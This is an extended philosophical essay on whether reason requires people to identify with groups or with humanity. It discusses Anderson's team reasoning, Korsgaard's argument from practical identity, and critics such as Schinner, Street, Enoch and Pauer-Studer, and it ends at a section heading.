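Global problems may call for international authority rather than a global identity, though. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, Stilz expects that a lasting solution to climate change will probably need international institutions with authority over matters that countries now control. These institutions may also have to attach significant costs to what states do. A country that faces a large enough penalty for polluting has a selfish reason to stop, even if its citizens don't think of themselves as members of humanity.

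Anderson's best answer is that someone has to set up such an institution and enforce its rules. Every country would prefer to leave that to the others, so they face the same dilemma over the institution itself. *Individuals, society and the world* defends a collective duty to establish a global institution to tackle climate change, and bases it partly on collective self-interest. That justification already assumes that people can ask what is in *our* interest.

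### When two clubs clash

Even someone willing to take a wider view may find that it doesn't settle her conflict. Schinner imagines a woman who belongs to the local wind band and the local football club, which both have events on the same evening. The wider identity "member of local clubs" includes both, but the advice that club members should go to their clubs' events doesn't help her, because she can't go to both. Schinner doubts that moving to still larger groups, and finally to humanity, would resolve the conflict.

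She contrasts this with a conflict in which one identity includes the other. A woman might feel that being a mother requires her to stay at home, while being a woman requires her to earn her own money. All mothers in this sense are women, so a rule that favours the larger group settles the conflict. The rule can't settle the conflict between the clubs because neither group includes the other.

The wider standpoint may still be useful if the woman uses it to ask which rules for resolving such clashes the members of both clubs could accept, rather than treating it as a third set of orders. They would probably accept "go where nobody can take your place". Under that rule, if she is the band's only trumpeter and the football team has four substitutes, she should play the trumpet. They might also accept "keep the promise you made first". As members of the same town, they could agree to keep a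 shared calendar, which neither club could do alone. Similarly, the footballer whose match clashes with the election could ask the league not to schedule matches during voting hours.

These rules can conflict, for instance if she promised the football team first. Sometimes all the members could accept either choice, and then the wider standpoint permits her to do whichever she likes. I don't think this is a serious failure. A theory of rational choice need not pick a single best option every time, and leaving people free to choose between two clubs doesn't require them to do anything wrong or foolish. But it does mean that the wider standpoint harmonizes the demands of different groups less completely than Anderson suggests.

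### Does the larger group always win?

Schinner has a more troubling objection to giving priority to larger groups. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the conflict is usually between a group and a separate individual who wants to maximize her own utility. If we treat that individual as a group of one, every other group she belongs to is larger and will always take priority over her. An employee whose company wants her to work late would always have to put her own needs aside, which hardly seems rational. If we don't treat the individual as a group, the procedure gives us no way to compare her claims with a group's.

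Personal ties such as friendship would also always come second to membership of humanity, even though most people's friendships matter far more to them. Schinner thinks that how important an identity is to a person's idea of herself should affect how much weight she gives it, and that Anderson does not properly allow for this.

Anderson's own example makes the objection especially awkward for her. The family includes the wife, so if the larger group always took priority, a wife who wanted a fair share of the food would have to give way to the family. Anderson's argument about women was meant to prevent this.

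Anderson can avoid this if the priority of larger groups concerns who must be able to accept a reason, not whose goals come first. If larger groups' goals came first, the employee would have to stay to help the company finish its order by Friday. But if a reason must be acceptable to everyone it affects, we should ask whether everyone could accept that employers may take any evening they like. Employees everywhere would have good grounds to refuse, so she may go home. The wife, too, must be able to accept how the family divides its food. She keeps her say when the group widens, and the wider group includes people who have no stake in her getting less.

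Friendship survives in the same way. Nearly everyone has a few people they care about most, so everyone could accept a rule that lets people give their friends extra time and help, but not one that lets people lie in court for them. How much an identity matters to someone can therefore count in her favour, unless others could reasonably object. This also fits Rawls's picture, in which the wider society keeps the peace among groups such as orchestras and clubs but doesn't decide what they do.

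I think this is the right way to read Anderson, but it changes her argument. A group no longer has authority just because it is larger. The company is larger than the employee's family, and the nation is larger than the company, but neither can settle a question for people it leaves out. Only the community of all humanity can settle a question for everyone, and anyone who accepts this could skip town and country and ask directly what everyone could accept. The intermediate steps explain how people might come to take the widest view, but they do not show that people who stop halfway are mistaken.

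### Useful to whom?

This makes Anderson's practical reasons more important, since she offers them to someone who has stopped partway to identifying with all of humanity. Schinner objects that they lead back to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each person is better off not identifying with humanity, whatever other people do.

Suppose that each of 8 billion people loses 10 units by cutting her emissions, and that each cut does 50 units of good, spread evenly over everyone. If all of them cut, each gains 50 and loses 10, so she is 40 better off. But her own cut brings her less than a hundred-millionth of a unit. If identifying with humanity leads her to make the cut, she loses 10 and gets practically nothing in return.

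Anderson can reply, as she does to other critics, that this calculation already assumes the standpoint of a separate individual. From humanity's standpoint, everyone identifying with everyone else is worth 40 to each member. This reply answers the criticism, but Anderson then can't use the 40 to persuade anyone who doesn't already identify with humanity.

Perhaps the argument can begin with people who already identify with their country. If everyone in a country with 1% of the world's population cuts their emissions, each loses 10 and gets back 1% of 50, or 0.5, which leaves them 9.5 worse off. A citizen who asks what "we" should do will therefore conclude that her country should leave the work to others. But if a group of countries with 30% of the world's people acted alone, each person would get back 15, for a net gain of 5. People therefore have a reason to cooperate with at least a fifth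 of humanity, and a larger group would do better still if each new member joined on condition that the others did. But this gives a member no reason to care about people whose cooperation makes no difference to her.

Anderson's dialectical argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on people gaining from a wider standpoint. The woman in the workshop looks for one because she can't make sense of her several commitments together, and someone in her position has a reason to look further even if she gains nothing. A nurse who moves abroad, for example, may have patients in one country and parents in another. She can't settle what she owes to both by considering only one country's interests, so she needs a standpoint that includes both countries.

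But this reason leads people to expand their group only as far as they need to resolve their own conflicts. If a man's family, job, church and political party are all in one country, he can harmonize their demands as a citizen of that country. The managers in a cartel may never feel any conflict with customers they don't know. Outsiders pay the high prices or live with the pollution, and the group's members may have no reason in their own lives to include them. Global environmental problems support Anderson's argument because they eventually affect the polluters too. Her argument is much weaker where a group can harm others and never suffer for it, just as mutual benefit gave constrained maximizers no reason to protect people with nothing to offer.

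### Can billions of people be a "we"?

It is also unclear whether humanity is the kind of group that can ask what "we" should do. Schinner distinguishes identifying *as* a human being from identifying *with* all human beings. Most people would readily do the first, but on Anderson's account, the second commits a person to acting only on reasons that everyone alive could accept and to trusting billions of strangers to do their part. Unlike a wind band, which can meet and decide what to play, humanity has no meetings or membership list.

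The same difficulty arises for anyone who thinks humanity ought to do something about climate change. An abstract for a talk by Niels de Haan in the University of Oslo's *Practical Philosophy Seminar* describes it. No individual can make a morally relevant difference, but an unorganized group is not a moral agent, so it seems the group can't have duties either.

Blomberg and Petersson (2024), in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, argue that people can have an obligation together without forming an organization. In their main example, three children are trapped in a burning building, one in one room and two in another. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, arrive from opposite sides and cannot communicate. They can rescue the children in either room, but only if both go there. This is a Hi-Lo game, in which saving two children is worth 2, saving one is worth 1 and going to different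 rooms is worth 0. It seems natural to tell the neighbours, "You must save the two children!" Neither could do it alone, so Blomberg and Petersson think the demand applies to the two of them together.

They hold that a group has such an obligation when it meets three conditions:

1. The action would bring about the morally best outcome available.
2. The members are able to do it together in the situation they are in.
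3. Each member is able, in that situation, to see things from the group's point of view, to reason about what "we" ought to do, and to recognize this action as something the group could do.

Agnetha and Benny meet all three conditions even if neither thinks in terms of "we". But Blomberg and Petersson say that a random selection of the world's people would not have a collective obligation merely because each is generally able to think as a group member. Something in the situation has to make that way of thinking available, such as a shared space or an obvious need for each other's help.

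They are "somewhat sceptical" about extending examples like theirs to very large groups, such as the affluent people who could together slow global warming. Agnetha can see who else is involved, knows that her help is needed and can tell what to do once she has picked a room. Someone who wonders how to help with climate change has none of these advantages, and she has other emergencies to attend to. All of humanity is an even harder case than the affluent, because it includes babies and people who have never heard of climate change, and they can't meet the third condition.

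Some of Blomberg and Petersson's points nevertheless help Anderson. They reject the common claim that humanity can't act together because too many people are unwilling, since being unwilling is different from being unable. A pianist and a flautist who refuse to play together are still able to play a duet. They also suggest that a moral demand can itself lead people to think as a group. Telling a crowd on an underground train "you must stop this attack" may make the passengers see themselves as able to stop it. Appeals to humanity could work the same way, although they have to reach far more people, who can't see one another.

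*Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* defends obligations that fall on everyone in the world. It accepts that we must be able to address a demand to someone, but argues that we can address a demand on humanity to individual people, because the demand requires something of them.

On Blomberg and Petersson's view, a group can have an obligation without any member being obliged to do her share. If Agnetha knows that Benny will stay outside, it would be pointless for her to run to the room with two children in it, though she and Benny are still jointly to blame if the children die. Similarly, humanity might be obliged to stop warming the planet while a particular person who knows that most others won't act has no duty to contribute.

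*On Individual and Shared Obligations* uses the term "individual incapability" for a related problem, which is that hardly anyone can significantly affect whether the world solves a problem of this size. Anderson's test handles this better than Blomberg and Petersson's account. "My contribution makes no difference" fails as an excuse here for the same reason the voter's excuse did.

Anderson might also deny that humanity has to act as one body. The group that acts together could be much smaller than the group that must be able to accept its reasons, which includes everyone. A baby can't help plan a climate policy, but the planners can still ask whether their policy would be acceptable from the baby's position. This seems to me the most promising reply, because it doesn't depend on billions of strangers trusting one another. But it weakens Anderson's explanation of why the test binds people.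 She said that members of a collective agent commit themselves to shareable reasons by acting together. If the planners and the baby don't act together, she needs another explanation of why the planners owe the baby a reason.

Even if humanity can be a "we", a person still has to decide whether the group's answer about what to do should take priority over her own. Blomberg and Petersson discuss a case of Alexander Dietz's in which two people set out to save two strangers, and one of them learns that her own child is in danger elsewhere. She can't do both, and she ought to carry on as a member of the rescue team but turn back as a parent. Blomberg and Petersson think that she has no neutral standpoint from which to weigh these answers, since she must already be reasoning either as an "I" or as part of a "we" when she chooses between them.

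Anderson would say that the widest standpoint includes the parent, her partner and the strangers, and that all of them could perhaps accept a rule that lets parents save their own children first. This may well be right, but we reach that verdict by thinking as members of humanity, and a parent who has never thought of herself that way can still ask why she should start. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that she already has, because she could not value being a parent, or anything else, without valuing her own humanity and everyone else's.

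## Does valuing anything commit a person to valuing humanity?

Anderson thought that people come to identify with humanity because their narrower identities leave them with problems they can't solve. If Korsgaard is right, nobody has to come to value humanity in this way, because anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing it, whether or not she has noticed. Philosophers call this kind of argument *transcendental*. It aims to show that we must accept something because it is a condition of something else we can't give up, which in this case is acting for reasons.

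### How the argument runs

Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, a series of lectures from 1992 that later became a book, begins with people's ability to think about their own desires. When a fox wants a hen, it goes after the hen. A person who wants something can step back and ask whether wanting it gives her a reason to act, and once she has asked, she can't go ahead without an answer. The rest of the argument can be set out in six steps:

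1. A reflective person needs reasons in order to act.
2. What she counts as a reason depends on who she takes herself to be. She therefore needs a *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself and from which she draws reasons.
3. She needs such identities because she is human. Being a nurse or a daughter can bind her only if she values herself as a being who needs identities like these.
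4. She must therefore value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so other people's humanity gives her reasons too.
6. She must therefore value everyone's humanity.

Korsgaard follows Kant in using "humanity" to mean the ability to choose one's ends by reasoning about them, rather than membership of the species.

Most people have a jumble of practical identities, and Korsgaard thinks ordinary speech reflects them. "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" expresses a norm for psychiatrists without using the word "ought". Someone who says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" means the act would conflict with who she takes herself to be. In Korsgaard's view, our reasons express our identities, and our obligations come from what those identities forbid.

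Kant held that a free will must follow a law that it gives itself. Korsgaard adds a distinction that he does not make. The *categorical imperative*, as she uses the term, tells a person only to act on principles that she could will as laws. The *moral law* tells her to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together, in a workable system of cooperation. The categorical imperative alone doesn't settle whom a person's law must cover, so someone can obey it without being moral. Applied to the farmer who promised to clear her end of the ditch, the possibilities look like this:

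| She thinks of herself as | Her law covers | On Saturday, she |
|---|---|---|
| a slave of her passions | the desire of the moment | does whatever she feels like doing |
| the steward of her own interests | her whole life | stays at home |
| one of a pair | the two farmers | works |
| a citizen of the kingdom of ends | all rational beings | works |

So far, Korsgaard agrees with Anderson, who borrowed the idea of practical identity from her. Both think the principle it is rational to act on depends on who one takes oneself to be. But Korsgaard thinks that one identity is not optional. A nurse can leave nursing, and a citizen can emigrate, but neither can stop being the kind of creature that needs some identity to act. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who asks whether it matters that such creatures live up to their identities has to say yes, because otherwise none of that person's own identities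 could give them a reason to do anything.

Korsgaard finds a real example of this step in the debate about liberalism. Some critics of liberalism argue that people need to belong to particular communities, which is a claim about all human beings. If one of them defends his loyalty to his village partly on this ground, he is using a reason he didn't get from his village. The example is persuasive about people who defend their loyalties in general terms, but a man who loves his village and has never asked why has made no claim about anyone else.

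Even the early steps are open to dispute. The farmer might decide to stay at home because of how she feels this morning, and deny that this commits her to anything on other mornings. Korsgaard thinks nobody can will an action this way, because if the farmer follows no principle that outlasts her desire, nothing distinguishes her from the desire that moves her. *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's later work, casts doubt on this argument. Korsgaard needs the argument to show that willing an action requires any principle at all, but even if it succeeds, it falls far short of establishing morality, because the farmer could follow the principle "stay at home whenever it benefits me" every Saturday.

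### The Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, offered a famous counterexample to her account of obligation. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous, the Mafioso may have to steel himself by asking how he could live with himself if he didn't do it. He is acting against his inclinations because of who he takes himself to be, so Korsgaard's account seems to imply that he is obliged to do it.

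Korsgaard accepted part of this in her reply, published with the lectures. She says the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, because he endorses it when he reflects, but she thinks he also has a deeper obligation to give up his way of life. In her view, someone who reflects shouldn't stop until he reaches an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. If the Mafioso asked why it matters that he is strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because he matters as a human being. The rest of the argument would then commit him to valuing his victims.

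*Deep Reflection* (2016) defends this reply, arguing that Cohen and later critics overlook how much wrongdoing Korsgaard can explain by inadequate reflection. In *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical Reason*, Pauer-Studer (2007) thinks the reply presents morality as something the Mafioso would accept if he thought harder, but doesn't show that he can't act without it.

The reply depends on the steps that follow it. If a person can't value his own honour without valuing humanity, the Mafioso has made a mistake that more thought would reveal. If those steps fail, he could reflect for as long as he liked and remain a Mafioso. The reply also seems to misidentify what he does wrong. Killing a shopkeeper who won't pay is wrong because of what it does to the shopkeeper, not because the killer stopped thinking too soon. Korsgaard can answer that these are two different faults. The killer wrongs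 the shopkeeper, and his failure to reflect explains why he doesn't see it.

Cohen also objected to Korsgaard's claim that an obligation is always a reaction to the threat of losing one's identity. Downing explains on his blog that Cohen thought an act can be typical of a person even if he believes it is wrong. For example, a man who thinks he shouldn't gossip may be a well-known gossip, and he won't lose his identity by repeating one more story.

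In the published book, Korsgaard grants that a person's identity can survive a few lapses, and that people take advantage of this when they do something wrong "just this once". This explains the temptation well but makes the obligation harder to explain, because one lie affects a person's integrity about as much as one vote affects an election. Korsgaard could borrow Anderson's answer to the voter. The liar should ask whether she could accept "just this once" as a reason every time it applied, and she couldn't, because it applies on every occasion.

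### Must the source of value be valuable?

Many readers have doubted that needing humanity commits a person to valuing it. It seems that something can be a condition of all value without being valuable itself. Nobody can value anything without oxygen, for example, but it doesn't follow that a stamp collector must value oxygen for its own sake.

In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), Korsgaard answers this objection by replacing her earlier general claim, that a condition of all value must itself be valuable, with an account of what it means to value a person. We value paintings by admiring or preserving them, but we value people mainly by caring about what matters to them and respecting what they choose. The stamp collector spends his evenings on his stamps because they matter to him, and he treats that as enough, even though he doesn't think the universe needs the collection. In Korsgaard's view,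 treating that as enough is already a way of valuing himself.

This is an improvement, because nobody treats oxygen like that. But it fits some cases less well. A parent who pulls her child out of a river thinks the child matters, and would be puzzled to hear that the rescue was worthwhile because she cared about it. Someone who believes a child's life has value whatever anyone thinks can say that the parent responds to that value rather than conferring it. Korsgaard rejects this view because she thinks we should explain value in terms of valuing, not the other way round. Her argument therefore has most force against people who agree with her about that.

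The philosopher Sharon Street denies that valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), she argues that our reasons depend on our values, which in turn depend on evolution, culture and our own history. She accepts that valuing something commits a person to other things. If a farmer wants a harvest and knows that she can't have one without water, she can't coherently deny that she has a reason to get water. But Street thinks that commitments like this only require people to be consistent in the values they already have. Two people who reason perfectly can therefore end up with very different reasons if they start from different values.

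Street's main criticism concerns the moment when the nurse steps back from all her identities and asks whether it matters that human beings live up to them. Street argues that we can answer a question about what matters only by relying on something we already value. If the nurse keeps some of her values, her answer will depend on which ones she keeps. If she sets them all aside, she has nothing to base an answer on. Korsgaard says she must then answer yes, but Street thinks the question no longer has an answer.

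Street considers Allan Gibbard's example of a Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, and who is fully informed and perfectly consistent. She accepts that he would have reason to torture people and would be making no mistake in doing so. She adds that actual human beings are very unlikely to be like this, because they share so much of their nature and history. Many people will find her conclusion about Caligula unacceptable, since we want to say that he has a reason to stop.

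Korsgaard's newer argument lets her reply that Caligula pursues suffering because it matters to *him*. He too treats what matters to him as worth pursuing, which is all she now means by valuing oneself. Because this requires so little, it is easier to believe that everyone values themselves, but it is also harder to see how doing so could lead to respect for anyone else.

### My humanity and yours

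If a person must value her own humanity, it doesn't follow, according to Korsgaard, that she must value everyone else's just because theirs is no different. Consistency forces me to admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons, as mine gives me reasons, but it doesn't make your reasons mine. Two chess players, for example, can each admit that the other has a reason to win without sharing it. Even if the inference worked, it would show only that I owe it to *myself* to treat you well, while Korsgaard wants to show that I owe it to you.

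Korsgaard argues against the idea that reasons are private, using Wittgenstein's argument against a private language as her model. Suppose someone has a sensation that she can't describe in any other way, and decides to call it "S". If "S" just means whatever makes her feel like saying "S", she can never use the word wrongly. But a word that nobody can use wrongly has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar, because to call something a reason for an act is to say that a person *should* do the act because of it, and so she must be able to fail to do it. One part of her makes the law and another part has to follow it. Korsgaard also says of words that however a person binds herself, she must be able to bind someone else in the same way.

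Korsgaard supports this with examples of how people treat one another. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will now be ignoring me and will probably feel that you should offer an excuse. In another example, a student asks her teacher for a meeting, the teacher says that she has a letter to finish, and they settle on three o'clock the next day. Korsgaard thinks they have reasoned together to a single decision. If reasons were private, each would have worked out alone what suited her and announced the result, repeating this until their announcements happened to match.

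In her most important example, a person is tormenting a stranger, and the stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realizes that he would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think that the other person ought to stop. If his objection would give someone else a reason to stop simply because he is a person, the stranger's objection gives him a reason to stop too.

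Korsgaard's comparison with language does not show that one person's reasons must also be reasons for others. As she points out, Wittgenstein's argument does not rule out a personal language, only one that nobody else could ever learn. By the same standard, the egoist's reasons can be public. The first farmer can explain to her neighbour that she gets 5 if he works while she stays at home. He will understand her completely, and even predict what she will do, without having any reason to help her get the 5. Korsgaard is right that we can hardly help understanding what people say to us in a language we know, but we can more easily resist treating what they say as a reason, as we do when we hang up on a sales call.

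The tormentor's resentment is better evidence, because it shows what he already believes. Korsgaard (2007) develops a similar idea in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*. If I expect you to treat my demand as a reason, I assume we share a point of view from which we can both see that it is one. An officer who gives an order with this expectation addresses the soldier as a person, and to that extent treats him as an equal. A farmer who would complain if her neighbour broke his promise makes the same assumption. She thinks her interests give him a reason, so she can hardly deny that his interests give her one.

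An egoist could avoid this by never complaining. She would dislike it when people hurt her, and would threaten them or pay them to stop, but she wouldn't think they had any reason not to hurt her. Hardly anyone lives like this, and few people would want to, but such a person could still act for reasons. Korsgaard's argument is therefore very strong against people who make claims on others, which is nearly everybody, but it doesn't show that anyone who acts must make such claims.

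Korsgaard's 2021 essay tries to close this gap by distinguishing two ways of valuing one's humanity. One is the way a woman might value her intelligence, protecting and developing it as a fine thing to have without caring about anyone else's. The other is the way a person might value her citizenship as the source of a right. If I say that I may vote because I am a citizen, I have to accept that other citizens may vote too. Korsgaard thinks humanity is like citizenship in this respect. When I treat my ends as good because I have chosen them, I claim a standing to decide what is worth pursuing, and everyone who can choose her ends has the same standing. On this view, forcing someone is like taking away her vote, and deceiving her is like tampering with her ballot.

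It is doubtful that an egoist claims any such standing. A citizen votes under a constitution that already covers everyone, whereas Sidgwick's egoist said only that her happiness was the rational end *for her*. Korsgaard thinks choosing an end involves more than this, because we expect others not to interfere with it and even to help us when we are in need. Someone who decides to write a book also commits her future self to working on it on days when she would rather not, so she already accepts that a choice can bind someone who doesn't feel like going along with it. The egoist can reply that her future self is still herself, and that she hopes other people will leave her alone but doesn't expect it as her due.

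Pauer-Studer grants, for the sake of argument, that people who value themselves must value others, but she thinks someone could still make it his principle to put his own interests first. He would make some concessions to other people but would not meet Kant's demand to treat them as ends in themselves. The comparison with voting helps Korsgaard here because citizens have equal votes, but it supports only an equal right to choose, which a person can respect while doing very little to help anyone.

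If the argument works, it may extend beyond human beings. Korsgaard argues that much of what we treat as good when we pursue our own ends, such as freedom from pain or seeing our offspring thrive, is also good for other animals. Only rational beings have to ask whether such things are worth pursuing, but she thinks that when we answer yes, we value any creature for whom things can go well or badly. An animal's cry can then give us a reason, just as a person's words can. People would owe something to a community larger than the kingdom of ends, and many of its members could never help make its laws.

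### Why care about being an agent?

David Enoch grants Korsgaard much more than Street does. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), he supposes that some aim or principle is a condition of being an agent, and asks why anyone should care. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but doesn't meet that condition. If Korsgaard tells a shmagent that she isn't really acting unless she values humanity, the shmagent can reply that she is happy to "shmact" instead.

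Enoch compares agency to chess. Someone who doesn't try to checkmate her opponent may not really be playing chess. But this gives her a reason to try only if she has a reason to play chess. Likewise, the requirements of agency would give us reasons only if we already had a reason to be agents, and the argument was supposed to explain where reasons come from.

Korsgaard's defenders reply that people can't decline to be agents as they could decline to play a game. In *Self-Constitution*, her later book on action, Korsgaard says that human beings are condemned to choose and act. Luca Ferrero argued in 2009 that anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, and so is already doing what agents do. She could decide to stop being an agent, for example by taking a drug that would leave her permanently unconscious, but she would make that decision as an agent.

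Enoch answered in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011) that being unable to escape something doesn't give it authority. A prisoner forced to play chess for the rest of her life may still have no reason to try to win. This seems right about chess, because the prisoner can judge the game by her other concerns. The argument is less clearly right about agency, since a person judging agency from outside would have to do so without using reasons.

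This reply defends only what agency actually requires. Perhaps nobody who asks for reasons can consistently be indifferent to all of them, but the Mafioso isn't indifferent. He weighs reasons, plans ahead and overcomes temptation, and he doesn't need to be a shmagent to reject morality. If he counts as an agent, morality can hardly be a condition of agency. If he doesn't, we have to explain what he is doing when he kills someone.

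### How can anyone act badly?

Pauer-Studer argues in her papers of 2006 and 2007 that if moral principles make up the will, it is unclear whose will a bad act comes from. If a gangster can act from his social identity while lacking a moral one, people don't need a moral identity in order to act. If instead his moral identity underlies and unifies all his others, it is hard to see how the gangster's code could conflict with it. Pauer-Studer prefers a more modest view, on which a rational person reflects critically on her ends and may use morality as one of several standards.

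Korsgaard answers in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that action can be defective and comes in degrees. She compares action to a house. A house is for shelter, so we can't understand what a house is without understanding that it should keep the rain out, but a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one. In her view, the function of action is to make a person the author of what she does, which she calls *self-constitution*, and a bad action performs this function badly.

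Korsgaard's example of a student named Jeremy, which Pauer-Studer retells, illustrates poor self-government. Jeremy wants to study but goes out for a walk first, meets a friend, ends up in a bar and comes home without having done any of the things he had good reason to do. Each step made sense to him when he took it, but he hardly decided how to spend his evening. Korsgaard takes the idea of better and worse self-government from Plato, who compared kinds of people to cities with different constitutions. Jeremy resembles a city in which every desire gets its turn. Plato ranks the tyrant, in whom one obsessive desire has taken over, lowest. A badly governed person can still act, just as a badly governed city can still go to war.

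This solves the logical puzzle. A standard can be part of the idea of an activity even though people often fall short of it, so bad action is possible. But it isn't clear that a lack of unity makes an action *morally* bad. Jeremy wasted his own evening and hurt nobody. A disciplined Mafioso, who plans a murder for months and carries it out despite his own squeamishness, seems far more in command of himself. If actions were better the more they unified the person, the murder might be a better action than Jeremy's trip to the bar.

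Korsgaard answers that the Mafioso's identity stays unified only as long as his circumstances suit him. His honour could one day require him to betray something else on which he has built his life, and he has no principle that would keep his identity unified if it did. She thinks only a person who governs herself by the moral law can be sure of remaining herself whatever happens. This may be true of many wicked people, but some seem to live to a contented old age without any such crisis. Good people also break down, sometimes because they are good. A doctor in a war may never recover from having to choose which of her patients to save.

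A further worry is that if worse actions are less fully a person's own, the Mafioso's murders seem less his own than his kindness to his mother. Yet we hold him responsible for the murders above all. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard's account has no adequate place for evil actions or evil people. Pauer-Studer likewise found it odd to say that a torturer is engaged in the same activity as a good person and merely doing it badly.

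Pauer-Studer has since become more hopeful, arguing in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (2017) that a theory like Korsgaard's can solve the problem by distinguishing two kinds of rules. Constitutive rules make an activity possible, as the rules of chess do. Regulative rules govern something that people could do anyway. A driver who breaks the speed limit, for example, is still driving. If the categorical imperative can also work as a regulative rule, an autonomous person can violate it. The Mafioso is then a complete agent who does wrong, which is surely how most people see him. But the more completely he can act while breaking the rule, the more Korsgaard needs some other way to show him that he is making a mistake.

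### Being human and belonging to a team

If all these objections fail, and everyone who acts must value everyone's humanity, Schinner thinks Anderson would have the proof she lacked that reason requires people to identify as human beings. Schinner adds that this identity should take priority over all others because they depend on it. People would then be rationally obliged to cooperate in every Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation is morally required.

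Korsgaard's lectures don't support the claim about priority. In a note, she says that the more fundamental laws need not always override the less fundamental ones, and that she hasn't explained how to settle conflicts between them. The Mafioso's code should give way because it requires him to destroy what gives it authority. But being a parent doesn't conflict with valuing humanity in that way, and a parent who saves her own child first hasn't denied that other children matter. So the argument in the lectures would show that people always have *some* reason to do what morality requires. To show that they always have most reason to do it, Korsgaard would need to explain which identity should take priority.

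Schinner's main reservation is that Korsgaard secures the duty but loses team reasoning. For Anderson, identifying with a group means asking what *we* should do and acting as part of a single body. Korsgaard moves freely between being a student or a psychiatrist and being a member of a nation, and each identity works like a role with its own rules. A citizen votes because voting is part of being a citizen, and she doesn't have to think of herself and the other voters as acting together. Similarly, a person can value herself *as* a human being and respect every other human being without identifying *with* humanity as a team.

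In the Hi-Lo game of rescuing the three children, Agnetha and Benny may both value the children's humanity and want to save as many of them as possible, but neither can work out from that alone which room the other will choose. To settle on the room with two children, each has to ask what they should do as a pair.

Korsgaard may have more to say about joint reasoning than Schinner allows. The moral law requires people to act on principles that they could all agree to act on *together*, and "go where the most children can be saved" is such a principle. The student and the teacher who settle on three o'clock make one shared decision, which is very close to what Anderson means by deliberating as "we". Korsgaard also says in a note that people can unite their wills, as friends, married couples and fellow citizens do, and that the united will sometimes has authority over what each of them does.

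But these people have a particular relationship to one another, or can at least talk. A person may owe respect to each of 8 billion people, one by one, without ever having reasoned with more than a few thousand of them. Schinner concludes that anyone who wants to use Korsgaard's argument to support team reasoning must first explain how being human is connected to identifying with all other humans. Schinner also concludes that Korsgaard, who doesn't distinguish the two, can't explain this.

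## Does identity justify moral principles, or presuppose them?

Anderson and Korsgaard both base what a person has reason to do on who she takes herself to be. Their critics suspect that this gets the order wrong. Suppose the man on his way to the interview stops for the lost child because he thinks of her as a fellow human being. For an identity theorist, seeing her that way gives him a reason to help. A critic will say that he had the reason as soon as he saw that she was lost, and that if he ought to see her as "one of us", it is because he already owes her something. If the critic is right, a theory that starts from identity assumes the morality it is meant to explain.

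### Does a principle bind only those who identify with it?

Pauer-Studer points out that people often have reason to follow principles that don't fit their identity. Being loud seems to be part of being a football fan, but fans who take the underground to a match should still be polite to other passengers, and "I'm a fan" is no answer to a passenger who complains. In her view, people's idea of themselves strongly influences what they feel committed to, but the force of a principle doesn't depend on that idea.

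Anderson or Korsgaard can reply that the fan is also a passenger and a human being, and that one of these other identities gives him a reason to be polite. But then they have to explain why he should act on his identity as a passenger rather than as a fan. If the answer is that other passengers deserve some peace, their claim on him justifies the principle, regardless of how he sees himself.

Anderson ties the universalizability test to membership of a group. Pauer-Studer answers that a person can ask, without joining a group, whether everyone could act on her principle. The farmer, alone, can ask whether everyone could break a promise whenever they wanted a free Saturday, see that they couldn't, and clear her end of the ditch. On this view, the kingdom of ends is the society that results when individuals adopt moral principles because they see that those principles are right.

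The two approaches can lead to different acts. Pauer-Studer quotes Sen's reading of Kant, that a person should follow such a maxim "no matter what others do". A farmer who universalizes alone and settles on "keep your promises" may have to work even if her neighbour is a known cheat. If she instead asks what the two of them can do together, she has to consider whether he will take part. She could avoid the difference by universalizing a conditional rule that excuses her when she has good reason to expect him to stay at home.

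Universalizing alone helps less in Hi-Lo, because everyone could follow either rule, "click on A" or "click on B". To prefer the first, a player has to compare what both players would get under each, which means asking what they should do together.

A larger difficulty for Pauer-Studer's account is explaining why the solitary farmer should apply the test at all. Pauer-Studer says that people adopt the principle because they see that acting on it is right. An egoist doesn't see this, and Anderson's account was attractive partly because it didn't require him to. So the argument shows that people can apply a moral principle without identifying with a group, but it doesn't justify the principle in a way an egoist would accept.

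### From a recommendation to a requirement

Korsgaard thinks moral principles bind people simply because people are agents. Pauer-Studer prefers the view that people come to see, by deliberating, that they have good reasons to accept these principles. This is partly because Korsgaard's view makes it hard to explain how anyone acts badly.

She thinks Anderson's method also fits the second view. Anderson lets the choice between maximizing expected utility and universalizing depend on the circumstances, and she supports identifying with humanity by appealing to historical experience. This method does not guarantee that the principles of rational choice will extend as far as morality. Yet Anderson concludes that when people identify with humanity, the principles of rational choice and the principles of morality are the same. Pauer-Studer sees this as a return to the strong Kantian claim that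 "rationality analytically entails morality".

This is only partly fair, since Anderson doesn't claim that morality binds everyone who acts. But her claim about people who *do* identify with humanity is close to true by definition. If a group's members must act only on reasons they could all accept, and the group is all of humanity, then they should act only on reasons everyone could accept, which is roughly what a Kantian means by morality. This explains what people commit themselves to by identifying with humanity, but not why they should identify with it.

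Anderson argues that neither egoism nor identification with the family is a good guide for the wife, and this argument raises a similar doubt. Pauer-Studer says the aim of the argument is "to grant women justice". If so, Anderson is using a standard of justice to choose between identities, so the standard can't depend on which identity the wife adopts. Anderson could answer that the wife will discover for herself that the family's standpoint is too narrow. But a wife who was content with her 2 units out of 13 might never discover this, and the division would still be unjust.

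### Quinn's dilemma

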